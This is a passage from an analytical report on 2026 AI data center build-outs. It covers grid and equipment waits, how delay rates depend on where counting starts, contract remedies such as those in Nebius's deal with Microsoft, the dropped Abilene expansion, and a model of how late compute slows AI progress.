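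Chip suppliers also depend heavily on the same few buyers. Anthropic and OpenAI each use chips from several makers. If every supplier expands production to meet the two companies' full plans, but the companies find power for only part of those plans, several suppliers will have unsold chips at once. Take-or-pay contracts would shift some of that loss to the two companies.

### Power

Developers were still looking for power in 2026 for proposed US data centers with a combined demand of about 600 GW. They had signed agreements with utilities for another 183 GW, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*. Before connecting a large customer, a utility has to study whether its lines and power plants can supply it, and often has to build new ones. The wait exceeds five years in some regions. In several metropolitan areas it has reached 7 to 10 years, according to Knuhtsen,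 Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Many of these requests come from projects that will never be built. By April 2026, Texas's grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large customers, nearly five times the state's record demand of about 85 GW. SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of this "phantom" demand. Builders often apply in several places and use only the best site, but the grid operator has to process every application.

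States have started to set conditions for joining the queue. Texas now requires proof that the applicant controls the site and a study fee of at least $100,000. Virginia will require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt from January 2027, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026). The collateral for a 1 GW site could reach $1.5 billion. These rules should shorten the queues eventually, but they make it harder for a small company to start a project.

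Electrical equipment also has long waits. Business Report says the transformers that connect power plants to the grid take more than three years on average to arrive, and large manufacturers such as GE Vernova and Hitachi Energy are booked out for three to four years on their main products. Building a new factory takes two to three years. Buyers pay deposits to hold their place, typically 10 to 15% for equipment that generates power on site, so the richest companies tend to be served first.

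Many builders now plan to generate their own electricity. By mid-2026 they had proposed 189 GW of gas generation on data center sites, about twice as much as six months earlier, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026). Crusoe, which builds the Abilene site, put up a 300 MW gas plant there while it waited for more grid power (Saxena, *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*, 2026). But the wait for new gas turbines is four to seven years, so much of the 189 GW is unlikely to open soon.

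#### What a delay costs

Builders accept expensive power because idle chips cost even more. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, tried to measure this trade-off. They calculated

speed-adjusted cost of energy = (capital cost + running cost + value of lost computing) ÷ energy delivered

and gave costs and energy in later years less weight, at a discount rate of 7% a year. The value of lost computing is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they wait and by the price of renting them, which the team set at $2.40 an hour for an H100.

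A site with 100,000 H100s would use about 100 MW on average. Each year of waiting would cost 100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.40 per chip-hour, or $2.1 billion. If a grid connection takes five years and solar panels with batteries take two, the grid site would lose three more years of computing, worth $6.3 billion. If the solar site's electricity costs 20 cents more per kilowatt-hour, it would pay about $175 million a year more for power, or $4.4 billion over 25 years. Solar would therefore be cheaper overall, and discounting makes the difference larger because most of the extra power costs come later.

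Using real weather and energy prices, the team found that solar with batteries was the cheapest choice in 85% of locations in the continental United States. This result assumed direct-current wiring, which wastes less energy but nobody has yet installed at this scale. If a gas plant took three years instead of four, solar would be cheapest in about 55% of locations and gas in 35%. The grid usually had the cheapest electricity, but the wait made it a more expensive choice overall.

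The estimate of lost computing is probably too high. A company that knows its site will be late can delay buying the chips or install them elsewhere, so it would lose only the profit on those hours, not the whole rent. If lost computing were valued at $1.61 an hour, a third less than the team assumed, grid power would be the better choice in about half of the locations. But the team argues that a chip in a frontier training run is worth more than its rental price. It also had to estimate grid waits from the queue for new power plants, which may move at a different speed from the queue for data centers.

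Data centers that generate their own power get about 80% of it from gas (S&P Global). Solar needs hundreds or thousands of acres, and the study assumes that builders can get this land without delay. Some companies can avoid the long wait for new equipment by renting turbines or finding spare ones, but Newkirk and colleagues expect that supply to run out as construction continues.

### Construction

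A large data center usually takes 18 to 24 months to build after it has its permits, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). The whole process, starting with the land purchase, can take more than four years. The outer building often goes up quickly. At a New Jersey site that DataOne was building for the neocloud Nebius, the shell went up very fast, but suppliers delivered parts late and the electrical and cooling systems took far longer. Installing these systems requires electricians and other specialists, who are in short supply. Goldman Sachs names shortages of labour and materials as the most common causes of delay. To reduce the need for workers on site, some builders now order large sections ready-made from factories.

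Almost half of the planned capacity in the United States belongs to first-time developers, The Week reports. DataOne had never built a data center in the country and planned to deliver its first 50 MW in four months. SemiAnalysis thinks it took 10 or 11 months, which would still be very fast for the industry. An experienced company would have allowed for late deliveries and bad weather in its schedule.

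Local opposition can stop an individual project, but it has a much smaller effect on the national total. In a Gallup poll, 71% of Americans said they would oppose an AI data center in their area. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico fell years behind after trouble with air permits and then a gas pipeline. Nine states with 41% of planned capacity have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause on data centers, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). But most pauses affect only projects not yet approved, which Rystad Energy puts at 16% of the capacity it expects. Rystad estimates that a new pause in Texas lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW, while slow construction is already pushing nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027–28 past its planned year.

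The table compares the typical waits. Builders can work on several of these steps at once, so the waits don't simply add up.

| Step | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing against a signed lease | Months | Epoch AI |
| Constructing a data center with permits | 18–24 months | Goldman Sachs |
| Solar panels and batteries on site | 2 years | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Transformers for power plants | Over 3 years | Business Report |
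| New gas turbines | 4–7 years | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Grid connection | 2.5–5 years in most regions, 7–10 in some cities | Newkirk and colleagues, Knuhtsen and colleagues |

In the United States, power takes the longest to get for a company starting from nothing, which helps explain why developers such as Anthropic rent from former cryptocurrency miners, who already have grid connections. Once a site has power, labour and equipment become the main risks.

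### How often are projects late?

In spring 2026 many news outlets reported that about half of the American data centers planned for that year would be delayed or cancelled. The claim began with a narrower forecast in *Data center outlook*, a report by Wang (2026) for the research firm Sightline Climate. Wang counted 16 GW of large projects due to open in 2026, of which about 5 GW was under construction and about 11 GW had only been announced. Wang expected 30–50% of the 16 GW not to open by the end of the year. Sightline Climate (2026) described this percentage as a share of global capacity.

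Bloomberg then reported that Sightline had counted 12 GW of US capacity due in 2026, with only about a third of it under construction (cited in Futurism, 2026). Other outlets shortened the story and eventually described late projects as cancelled. Sightline itself forecast delays, which it attributed to power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). In July the firm Currence published the same figures as Sightline's February report (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*), so Currence's figures don't independently confirm Sightline's.

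In June, SemiAnalysis objected that Sightline tracks mostly large, publicly announced projects and misses much of what is being built. It calculated from satellite images that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction for their own use. It also argued that most of the supposedly late capacity came from early announcements and should never have been expected in 2026. Its own forecast of the capacity that North American cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months.

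The first objection is convincing. If 30–50% of Sightline's 16 GW were late, between 8 and 11 GW would still open in 2026. Only 5 GW was under construction in February, and Sightline says building takes 12 to 18 months, so the other 3 to 6 GW would have to come from projects with no visible work that finished within ten months. Either Sightline's forecast was too optimistic or it had missed a lot of construction, and other data suggest the latter. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW opening worldwide in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), while Goldman Sachs counted 8.5 GW in the United States alone. Sightline includes only data centers above 50 MW, which may explain some of the gap.

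SemiAnalysis has its own interest in the dispute because it sells a competing dataset. A forecast that hardly changes also isn't necessarily accurate. The firm cites as a success its prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. That prediction matched CoreWeave's own target, but in June nobody could know whether CoreWeave would meet it.

#### Why the rate depends on where counting starts

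Suppose 100 projects of equal size are due to open within a year. Construction has started on 40 of them, and 30 of these open on time. Another 20 have permits and power but have not started construction, and 8 of these open on time. The remaining 40 have only been announced, and 2 of these open on time.

| Where counting starts | Projects counted | Open on time | Late or never built |
|---|---|---|---|
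| Announcement | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| Permits and power secured | 60 | 38 | 37% |
| Construction under way | 40 | 30 | 25% |

All three rates describe the same projects, so a newspaper could correctly report that most data centers are late, and a builder that three quarters open on time. Counting capacity instead of projects can widen the gap, because announced projects tend to be larger. If the 40 announced projects were 500 MW each and the other 60 were 100 MW each, 82% of the capacity would be late.

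Estimates of delays for projects due within about a year are fairly consistent. Goldman Sachs found that 72% of data centers scheduled for the following four quarters had historically opened on time and 28% had not. Sightline, using a different set of projects, found that 26% of capacity slipped in 2025. Goldman Sachs expected delays to become more common, with about 60% of capacity due in the next year and 50% of capacity due in the next two years arriving on time.

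The share of announced capacity likely to be built falls further for later dates. Rystad Energy expects companies to build 121 GW of the 300 GW they have announced for 2027–2030. Its figures imply about 66% of the capacity planned for 2027–28 and only 26% for 2029–30. Much of the later capacity is an option on a site that the owner may never use. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of construction sites, warns in *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* that some firms also use 2027 as a placeholder date.

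#### Timelines of individual sites

SynMax judged about 40% of the AI construction sites it surveyed to be at risk of delay, and the companies involved denied it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center* (2026). Records of individual sites are more useful than such totals because outsiders can compare what was promised with photographs of the site. In the table, the Shackelford County record comes from SynMax and the others from SemiAnalysis.

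| Site | What the builder promised | What outsiders saw |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey | 100 MW by the end of 2025 | About 25 MW running in mid-December |
| Core Scientific, Denton, Texas | Part of 250 MW for CoreWeave by the end of 2025 | Several buildings without cooling equipment in late October |
| Cloudburst, San Marcos, Texas | First 50 MW in the third quarter of 2026, later the fourth | No work on the building's shell by June 2026 |
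| Oracle and OpenAI, Shackelford County, Texas | 1.4 GW in the second half of 2026 | Six plots cleared in April 2026, with building work on one |

Analysts chose these sites to illustrate delay, so the examples can't show how common delay is. Epoch AI tracks the largest sites more systematically. In September 2026, its AI data center database covered 86 sites and about 44% of the world's AI computing power. For each site, it looks for the dates when work on the ground starts, when the first power is live, and when the site reaches 1 GW. If nothing more exact is available, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

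Data centers take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). The database mostly includes projects far enough along to be visible, so its average would underestimate the time for a project that has only been announced.

Despite the delays, the largest sites have kept growing quickly. The largest AI data center had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025. The record has doubled about every seven months, and Colossus 2, with 1.11 million in November 2026, is close to that trend. Construction overall is also still expanding. Cleanview counts 58 GW under construction in the United States, nearly as much as the 65 GW already operating. New starts fell 28% in the third quarter of 2026 and recovered in October, but three very large buildings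 made up more than a third of October's total, so that month alone is weak evidence of the trend.

### Forecasts to 2030

In 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need about 9 GW if earlier trends continued. Colossus 2 probably draws a little over 1 GW, so the largest site would have to grow about eightfold by 2030, doubling in power roughly every 16 months. Since mid-2024 the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months, so growth could slow and still reach 9 GW by 2030.

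The faster pace would take the record above 30 GW by the end of 2030. A site of that size would use a quarter of the capacity that Rystad Energy expects the whole country to add in four years, so a slowdown is very likely. Even 9 GW would cost up to $450 billion at Huang's price, compared with the $730 billion that analysts expected for all AI capital spending in 2026. Power and money could therefore limit a single machine long before they limit the industry. Training across several sites would spread out the demand for power but cost about the same in total.

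The 2026 International AI Safety Report concludes that the computing power used for each frontier model could keep growing at its current rate until around 2030 without reaching a fundamental limit in chip manufacturing or energy production. This is a judgment about what is technically possible, so particular sites could still open late. The report also warns that companies may sharply cut their spending if AI earns too little.

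These forecasts are compatible with a shortage today, because capacity can grow fast and still arrive too late. If planned capacity doubles every year and every site opens six months late, developers always have about 71% of what they planned, even though their capacity still doubles every year. The shortage gets worse when demand grows faster than expected, as it did for Anthropic in early 2026 (Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026)).

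The shortage also depends on who holds the chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five large American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% to 51% of those running worldwide. The rest served other companies and other uses, such as choosing advertisements. A developer with enough money can rent some of that capacity, as Anthropic did from SpaceX, so its supply can grow faster than the world's.

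The five developers can't keep growing faster than total chip production indefinitely. Even if they took every chip in the world, their computing capacity would grow only by a factor of 2 to 2.6, less than they need for two years of growth at the current pace. After that, they could grow only as fast as total production. Annual spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion, and Epoch AI thinks that speeding up production enough to maintain the developers' current pace would require dramatic economic changes.

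## What happens when a promised data center is late or cancelled?

When a data center is late, someone has usually already spent money on land, equipment or loan payments, and that spending earns nothing until the site opens. Contracts divide this cost between the builder, the cloud company and the AI developer, but even a developer with strong legal protection may be left without the chips it needs for training.

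### What the contracts provide

In September 2025 Nebius, the Amsterdam neocloud, agreed to rent Microsoft about $17.4 billion of computing over five years from its new data center in Vineland, New Jersey. Nebius delivers the chips in tranches, blocks with their own delivery dates. If a tranche is late, Nebius has a grace period, according to its *Form 6-K* (2025), a notice to investors. After that it can offer Microsoft capacity somewhere else, and if it has none, Microsoft can cancel that tranche. The agreement also includes liquidated damages for late delivery, meaning compensation agreed in advance, but the notice doesn't give the amount.

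Microsoft can end the whole agreement if Nebius commits a serious breach and fails to fix it within 60 days. A single late tranche probably wouldn't count as a serious breach because it has its own remedy, so Microsoft would still have to pay for the other tranches.

| Stage | What the agreement provides | Who carries the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius has not yet secured its financing | Neither side has obligations yet | Both lose time and have no claim on each other |
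| The delivery date passes and the grace period runs | Microsoft can't yet end the tranche | Microsoft waits, and Nebius receives no payment for the tranche |
| The grace period ends and Nebius has other capacity | Microsoft uses that instead | Nebius, which has to find it |
| The grace period ends and Nebius has nothing else | Microsoft can end the tranche | Nebius keeps the chips and any debt, and Microsoft has to look elsewhere |
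| The chips are running but fail too often | Microsoft gets credits or can end the tranche | Nebius, through lower bills |

Microsoft promised about $6.96 billion of the total upfront, spread over nine tranches, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026). If the tranches were equal, each would bring Nebius about $770 million upfront and then about $19 million a month. Microsoft owes this money only when the chips are installed and available, so a late tranche leaves Nebius without cash it planned to use to pay for part of the equipment.

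Microsoft's loss is harder to estimate. Three months of an average tranche cost about $97 million at the contract price. If Microsoft could rent similar chips for 20% more, the delay would cost it about $19 million, which the damages might well cover. If it couldn't find any chips, it would lose whatever it could have earned with them. That could be several times the rent, and damages agreed in advance are unlikely to match it.

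Vineland fell behind its builder's target, with only about a quarter of the promised power running in mid-December 2025. Nebius delivered the first tranche in November 2025 and the second in February 2026. Without the agreed dates, outsiders can't tell whether either tranche was late under the contract. At the end of 2025, Nebius held about $1.58 billion that customers had paid for future services, though it didn't say how much came from Microsoft. Customers who prepay also risk having to claim their money back alongside other creditors if the supplier fails.

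Providers often deliver capacity in stages. IREN, a bitcoin miner that is moving into AI, signed a $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft in November 2025 and delivered the first of four stages in August 2026. It expected to deliver the other three by the end of the year, according to The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026). Anthropic's contract with Lambda and Google's with SpaceX protect the customer against late delivery. Other terms are harder to compare because companies may remove confidential passages before filing a contract, as CoreWeave did with its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI and its agreement with Meta.

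Customers who rent chips on demand have much less protection. Nebius's general terms (2025) allow it to refuse them when it is short of capacity, and it accepts no liability if a shortage delays the service.

Many long contracts also have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when something outside its control, such as a storm or a government order, prevents it from doing what it promised. A supplier that successfully relies on the clause generally owes no damages, so the customer bears the losses from the delay. Tenants can use the clause too, as Oracle did in New Mexico.

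### The Abilene expansion

Abilene, in West Texas, is the first site of Stargate, a data center programme of up to $500 billion involving OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Crusoe builds and owns the data center, Oracle leases it and installs its own Nvidia chips, and OpenAI uses them. The plan was for eight buildings and 1.2 GW.

From the middle of 2025 the three companies discussed expanding the campus to about 2 GW, and in September the partners announced a possible extension of 600 MW. That would not quite bring the campus to 2 GW, perhaps because the 600 MW counted only IT power. The buildings that Crusoe later designed for Microsoft next door have 672 MW of IT power and a 900 MW power plant. At that ratio, 600 MW of IT power would need about 800 MW in total, which would bring the campus to 2 GW.

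Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported on 6 March 2026 that the two companies had dropped the expansion. A source told Reuters that OpenAI would get the expansion's 600 MW at another campus already under construction (*Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan*, 2026).

Three days later Oracle called the media reports about Abilene "false and incorrect". Its statement covered the existing buildings, two of which were running, and a separate agreement to develop 4.5 GW for OpenAI. It did not mention the expansion lease, so it did not deny Bloomberg's main claim. Oracle also had a reason to defend itself strongly, because shareholders were suing it over its disclosures about its building programme. Bloomberg's Ed Ludlow replied that the companies were not going ahead with the expansion lease but that the 4.5 GW agreement remained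 on track, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, settled the question by writing that OpenAI had considered expanding the site but chose to put the capacity elsewhere.

#### Why the talks failed

Bloomberg's anonymous sources blamed financing and OpenAI's often-changing forecasts of its own needs, according to *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre* in The Business Times. Both explanations are plausible. Oracle reportedly had more than $100 billion of debt from its Stargate commitments and was spending more cash than it brought in. By September it was signing over $30 billion of AI contracts in a single quarter that required no extra money from Oracle, because customers paid in advance or brought their own hardware (龙, in *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese report on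 Oracle's call with investors). OpenAI's forecasts did change, with its projected computing spending to 2030 rising by a quarter between February and July 2026.

Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* relays a different "real reason" from The Information. The extra power would not arrive for about a year, and by then Nvidia would be selling its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas* likewise reports that OpenAI wanted to put Rubin chips in a different data center instead of adding more of the current Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware repeats the claim that producing a token with Rubin costs a tenth as much as with Blackwell. That figure matches Nvidia's marketing, and buyers may see a smaller gain.

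The wait for power and the newer chips explain why OpenAI didn't want more Blackwell chips at Abilene, but not why it didn't wait and put Rubin chips there. Crusoe designed Microsoft's buildings on the neighbouring land for the next generation of chips, and Microsoft accepted a wait until mid-2027. OpenAI's other sites with Oracle were not clearly faster. In June 2026 Oracle expected the first customer equipment at two of them in the first half of 2027 and at two more in the second half, according to HeadTopics' *Oracle's Massive AI Infrastructure Bet*. So money, changed forecasts or the lease terms probably also played a part.

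Reliability problems may have made the talks harder. Early in 2026, winter weather damaged the liquid cooling and took buildings offline for days. Bloomberg's sources said this had strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe, but both companies said their relationship remained strong.

#### Who took the space

Crusoe needed another tenant. According to Bloomberg's sources, Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and began trying to attract Meta, because Nvidia wanted the new buildings to use its chips rather than those of its rival AMD. Meta considered a lease, but Microsoft took the project. On 27 March Crusoe (2026) announced that it would build two data center buildings and a power plant for Microsoft and expected to power the first building in mid-2027. O'Brien (2026) notes in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* that Microsoft and OpenAI would become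 neighbours just as they were increasingly developing AI separately.

OpenAI's withdrawal seems to have done Crusoe little harm, since Crusoe announced the new tenant three weeks after Bloomberg's report. In Wyoming, however, Crusoe paused a planned data center after failing to win customers including Google, according to *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan* (Collins, 2026). A builder can more easily find a replacement tenant when it has a powered, working campus next door.

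#### The site today

The cancelled expansion did not affect the original eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reconstructs when each one began operating.

| Buildings | In use from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late September 2025 | Crusoe's announcement and satellite images |
| 2 | Late December 2025 | Regulatory filing and satellite images |
| 3 and 4 | About late May 2026 | Epoch AI's estimate |
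| 5 and 6 | By 10 September 2026 | Oracle's statement to investors |
| 7 and 8 | About early November 2026 | Epoch AI's estimate, from the pace of building 3 |

The eight buildings would have a total of 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Colossus 2. Oracle has confirmed only the first six, which total 618 MW. Outside estimates can count capacity before it is running. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four working buildings, but it revised this after Oracle posted that only 200 MW was in operation.

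Whether Abilene was late depends on which completion date is used. Tom's Hardware gave mid-2026 for the last six buildings, and the site missed that date by several months. At the end of March, Crusoe announced that it expected to finish by the end of 2026, and it appears to have done so.

### Oracle's other sites for OpenAI

In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Oracle had moved the completion of some of its other data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028. Oracle and OpenAI disputed this. Later schedules fit either account because large sites open in stages. Under Oracle's June schedule, the first equipment would arrive during 2027 at sites in New Mexico, Michigan, Wisconsin and Shackelford County, Texas. Epoch AI projected in April that all four sites would be finished at the end of 2028. Oracle could meet every contractual milestone in 2027 and still complete the sites in 2028. Outsiders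 don't have the contract dates that would settle the matter.

The first phase at Shackelford County may still be on schedule. According to Epoch AI, the builder, Vantage, planned to hand over the first of ten buildings in late 2026. In June, Oracle expected the first machines there in the first half of 2027, which fits that plan because Oracle can install its chips only after the handover. The announced 1.4 GW is the IT power of the whole campus, which Epoch AI doesn't expect to be complete until the end of 2028. HeadTopics reported 115 MW of live power at the site in June, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* found no IT power online in July. Both can be true, since a building can have electricity before it has chips.

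#### Project Jupiter

The clearest example of a dispute over who pays is Project Jupiter in New Mexico, where STACK Infrastructure is building four large data center buildings for Oracle. The site had already run into trouble with air permits and a gas pipeline. On 10 September 2026 Oracle's co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, told investors that construction was going well and that Oracle was still working on the air permit. He said the site would run on Bloom fuel cells, which have very low emissions, and that neither New Mexico nor Wisconsin would affect Oracle's forecasts for its 2027 financial year.

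That reassurance covered very little, because Oracle's 2027 financial year ends in May 2027 and customers were not due to begin installing equipment in New Mexico until the first half of 2027. Even if the site were on time, it would have earned almost nothing by May.

Two weeks later, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice over energy delays, according to Wheatley's *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (2026). Oracle sought protection from rent payments if delays affected the planned 2028 opening, reports Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*. Oracle said it was not leaving the project and that both sides remained aligned.

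A lease can require rent from a fixed date even if the building has no electricity. If Oracle's claim succeeds, the developer would have to cover its costs, including any loan payments, without that rent until the site opens. If the claim fails, Oracle would pay rent on a data center it can't use. Companies often send such notices early because they can lose the right to make the claim if they wait too long, so the notice alone doesn't prove that Oracle expected to miss 2028. If Oracle's contract with OpenAI has no matching clause, Oracle could escape the rent and still owe OpenAI for late delivery.

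### A delay that reached a customer

CoreWeave rents a former bitcoin mine in Denton, Texas, from Core Scientific, which is converting it into a data center of about 260 MW. CoreWeave installs the chips and planned to rent the finished capacity to OpenAI. In February 2025 Core Scientific announced that one of its data centers would be delayed from 2025 to early 2026. The site was probably Denton, according to iTiger's *US AI Data Center Narrative Shifts*. Microsoft cut back its contracts with CoreWeave because of the delays there, according to the same report, which relies on unnamed sources. OpenAI later signed a $12 billion deal for servers at the site.

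Heavy summer rain and wind then kept contractors from pouring concrete and set work back about 60 days. This delayed completion by several months, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). If the February warning was about Denton, the weather made an existing delay worse.

| Date | Power for AI chips at Denton |
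|---|---|
| End of May 2025 | 8 MW |
| End of December 2025 | 67 MW |
| Early March 2026 | 131 MW |
| Early July 2026 | 262 MW |

These figures come from Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*. Chip installation lagged behind the power supply. In January 2026 CoreWeave had more than 16,000 GPUs running there, according to internal messages obtained by The Information and described in The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026). That is about 40,000 H100-equivalents if each GPU counts as about 2.5, as a GB200 does. Epoch AI put the site's capacity at 65,000 H100-equivalents at the end of December.

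Nobody has published how the companies divided the cost. Epoch AI lists the early capacity as "billable" megawatts, which suggests that Core Scientific could charge CoreWeave only for finished space. CoreWeave had chips to install and a customer waiting. It told investors that a third-party developer was late but repeatedly declined to name the developer, according to Bisnow. Core Scientific's chief executive, Adam Sullivan, criticised the industry's unrealistic timelines and said builders had to secure generators and skilled contractors early.

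CoreWeave had tried to buy Core Scientific for $9 billion in shares, which would have given it ownership of 1.3 GW of sites and more control over construction. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer.

Customers can also cancel projects. In October 2026 Microsoft cancelled a British data center project of the neocloud Nscale, and Wheatley (2026) reported in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* that the cancellation might endanger Nscale's plan to sell shares to the public. Nscale has also agreed to supply Anthropic. If it raises less money than planned, it may have trouble building for its other customers. This is an inference, and none of the companies has reported such an effect.

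### What buyers do instead

A developer with a late site first looks for capacity it can use immediately. Some buyers now take sites of 20 to 30 MW, which are too small for most large tenants and probably easier to connect to the grid. A 25 MW site can run about 12,000 GB200 chips, or 30,000 H100-equivalents. That is useful for inference and experiments, but it is about half of what OpenAI probably used to train GPT-4.5. Using several such sites for one training run involves the same network problems that make distant chips hard to pool.

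Short-term renting is faster but expensive. If 100 MW of capacity, about 48,000 GB200s, arrives three months late, renting a replacement would cost about $1.2 billion at the $8,400 per chip that Google pays SpaceX each month, minus any rent the developer saves at the late site. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026 was for unexpected demand, not a reported delay, but a developer whose site is late has to rent in the same market.

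Suppliers can also move work between sites. Magouyrk told investors that Oracle had spread its risk and that large sites open in stages, so one delay wouldn't cause a sudden shortfall in a quarter's deliveries. A supplier with many sites can offer the substitute capacity that a contract like Microsoft's with Nebius calls for, but a supplier with a single large site usually can't. A developer can also reduce its exposure to delays by ordering from several suppliers, if its software runs on all of their chips.

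The last option is to wait for better chips. A simple comparison counts the total computing a developer gets by a fixed end date. If newer chips do k times as much work per dollar, waiting gives more in total when

wait < period of use × (1 − 1/k)

Over five years, waiting for chips that are twice as good provides more total computing if the wait is shorter than 2.5 years. After a one-year wait, the newer chips would provide 2 × 4 = 8 units of work by the end of the period, compared with 5 from the older ones. But the developer would have none of this computing in the first year, while its rivals trained new models and its customers ran into usage limits. Comparing total computing therefore overstates the case for waiting, unless the developer has to wait anyway. If a building has no power for a year, as at the Abilene expansion, ordering older chips for it gains nothing.

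### Rental prices and smaller developers

Old chips have also kept their value better than this comparison assumes. Magouyrk said that every GPU contract that expired in Oracle's June–August quarter had been renewed or resold at 20% above the original price, and that most of the chips were at least four years old, which makes them about as old as the first H100s or older. He also said GPU utilisation was 97.9%, presumably meaning the share of chips rented to customers rather than how hard the chips were working. Oracle made these claims to investors, but they fit with the sharp rise in H100 rental prices that SemiAnalysis found.

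Late sites probably contributed to these increases, because buyers whose sites are delayed compete for chips that are already running. But demand was also growing quickly, and no published estimate separates the two causes. The pressure may have eased by December, when The Information reported falling rental rates. If so, buyers who had signed long contracts at the summer's prices would have been paying more than the market rate.

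Smaller developers have fewer alternatives, since suppliers increasingly want long commitments and large advance payments from them. The startup Arcee lost a deal when its partner's data center was late. OpenAI could wait for Denton because it had other sites, but a startup that depends on one supplier may have no other cluster for its next training run and not enough money to rent one at short notice.

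### Links between late sites and late models

In the published accounts of Abilene, Denton and New Mexico, nobody names a model that came out late because of the site. Each step between a late data center and a late model has been documented, but in different cases. Arcee lost its deal because of a late data center. Altman said a lack of GPUs delayed GPT-4.5 for most subscribers, but he didn't blame any particular site. Magouyrk said OpenAI used Abilene to train GPT-6 Astra, which it released shortly before his September call.

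The effect of the Denton delay on OpenAI can only be inferred. At the end of 2025 the site was at most 195 MW short of its full size, a gap equal to about 10% of the 1.9 GW OpenAI then had in use. Some of the missing capacity was not due by then, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI only the likely user. A gap of that size would have made OpenAI's shortage worse, but OpenAI could have protected any one model by moving chips from other work.

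A late building may have held back GPT-6 Astra, which was trained at the Abilene site. According to a regulatory filing, building 4 was due to be completed before 24 March 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that it began operating about two months later, together with building 3. During those two months OpenAI had about 255,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene instead of up to 509,000. However, the filing may have covered only the construction work, with the chips due later, and neither OpenAI nor Oracle has said how many buildings Astra needed. The abandoned expansion can't have delayed any model so far, because its power would not have arrived before about March 2027.

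## How much does a shortage or delay slow the progress of AI models?

No published account links a late model to a particular data center that opened late, so the effect has to be estimated. The estimate is how much earlier the developer would have reached the same level of capability if all its computing capacity had arrived on schedule. It depends mostly on whether researchers can keep improving their methods without the missing chips, and published studies disagree about that.

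### From late chips to lost months

Suppose a developer's computing power grows by a factor of g each year. If all its new capacity arrives d years late, it always has the amount it had planned to have d years earlier, so

share of planned computing power = g^(−d)

With fourfold growth and a six-month delay, that is 4^(−0.5), or half.

Chips are only one source of progress. Better training data, model designs and post-training let a developer get more out of the same number of operations, as if it had more chips. If these improvements multiply the effect of computing power by a each year, then effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gain from better methods) grows by a factor of g × a. The delay still costs the developer a factor of g^d. The time it falls behind is the time its plan would have needed to grow by that factor:

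time lost = d × ln g ÷ ln(g × a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With g = 4, a = 3 and a six-month delay, this gives 0.5 × 1.39 ÷ 2.48, or about 3.3 months. The developer loses a little over half of the delay because growth in computing power supplies a little over half of its progress, and better methods continue to supply the rest.

By the same reasoning, a developer with a share f of its planned computing power is ln(1/f) ÷ ln(g × a) years behind. The gap at Denton at the end of 2025 was at most 10% of OpenAI's capacity, which works out to about two weeks of lost progress. A delay that short would be hard for an outsider to detect from OpenAI's release dates.

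The formula assumes that the developer stays behind schedule, as it would if every later site also opened late. If one site opens late and the developer then returns to its planned capacity, it loses only the training and experiments it would have done in the meantime, and much of the gap in progress closes.

### Which growth rates to use

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. OpenAI's total computing capacity grew at a similar rate, about 4.1 times a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025.

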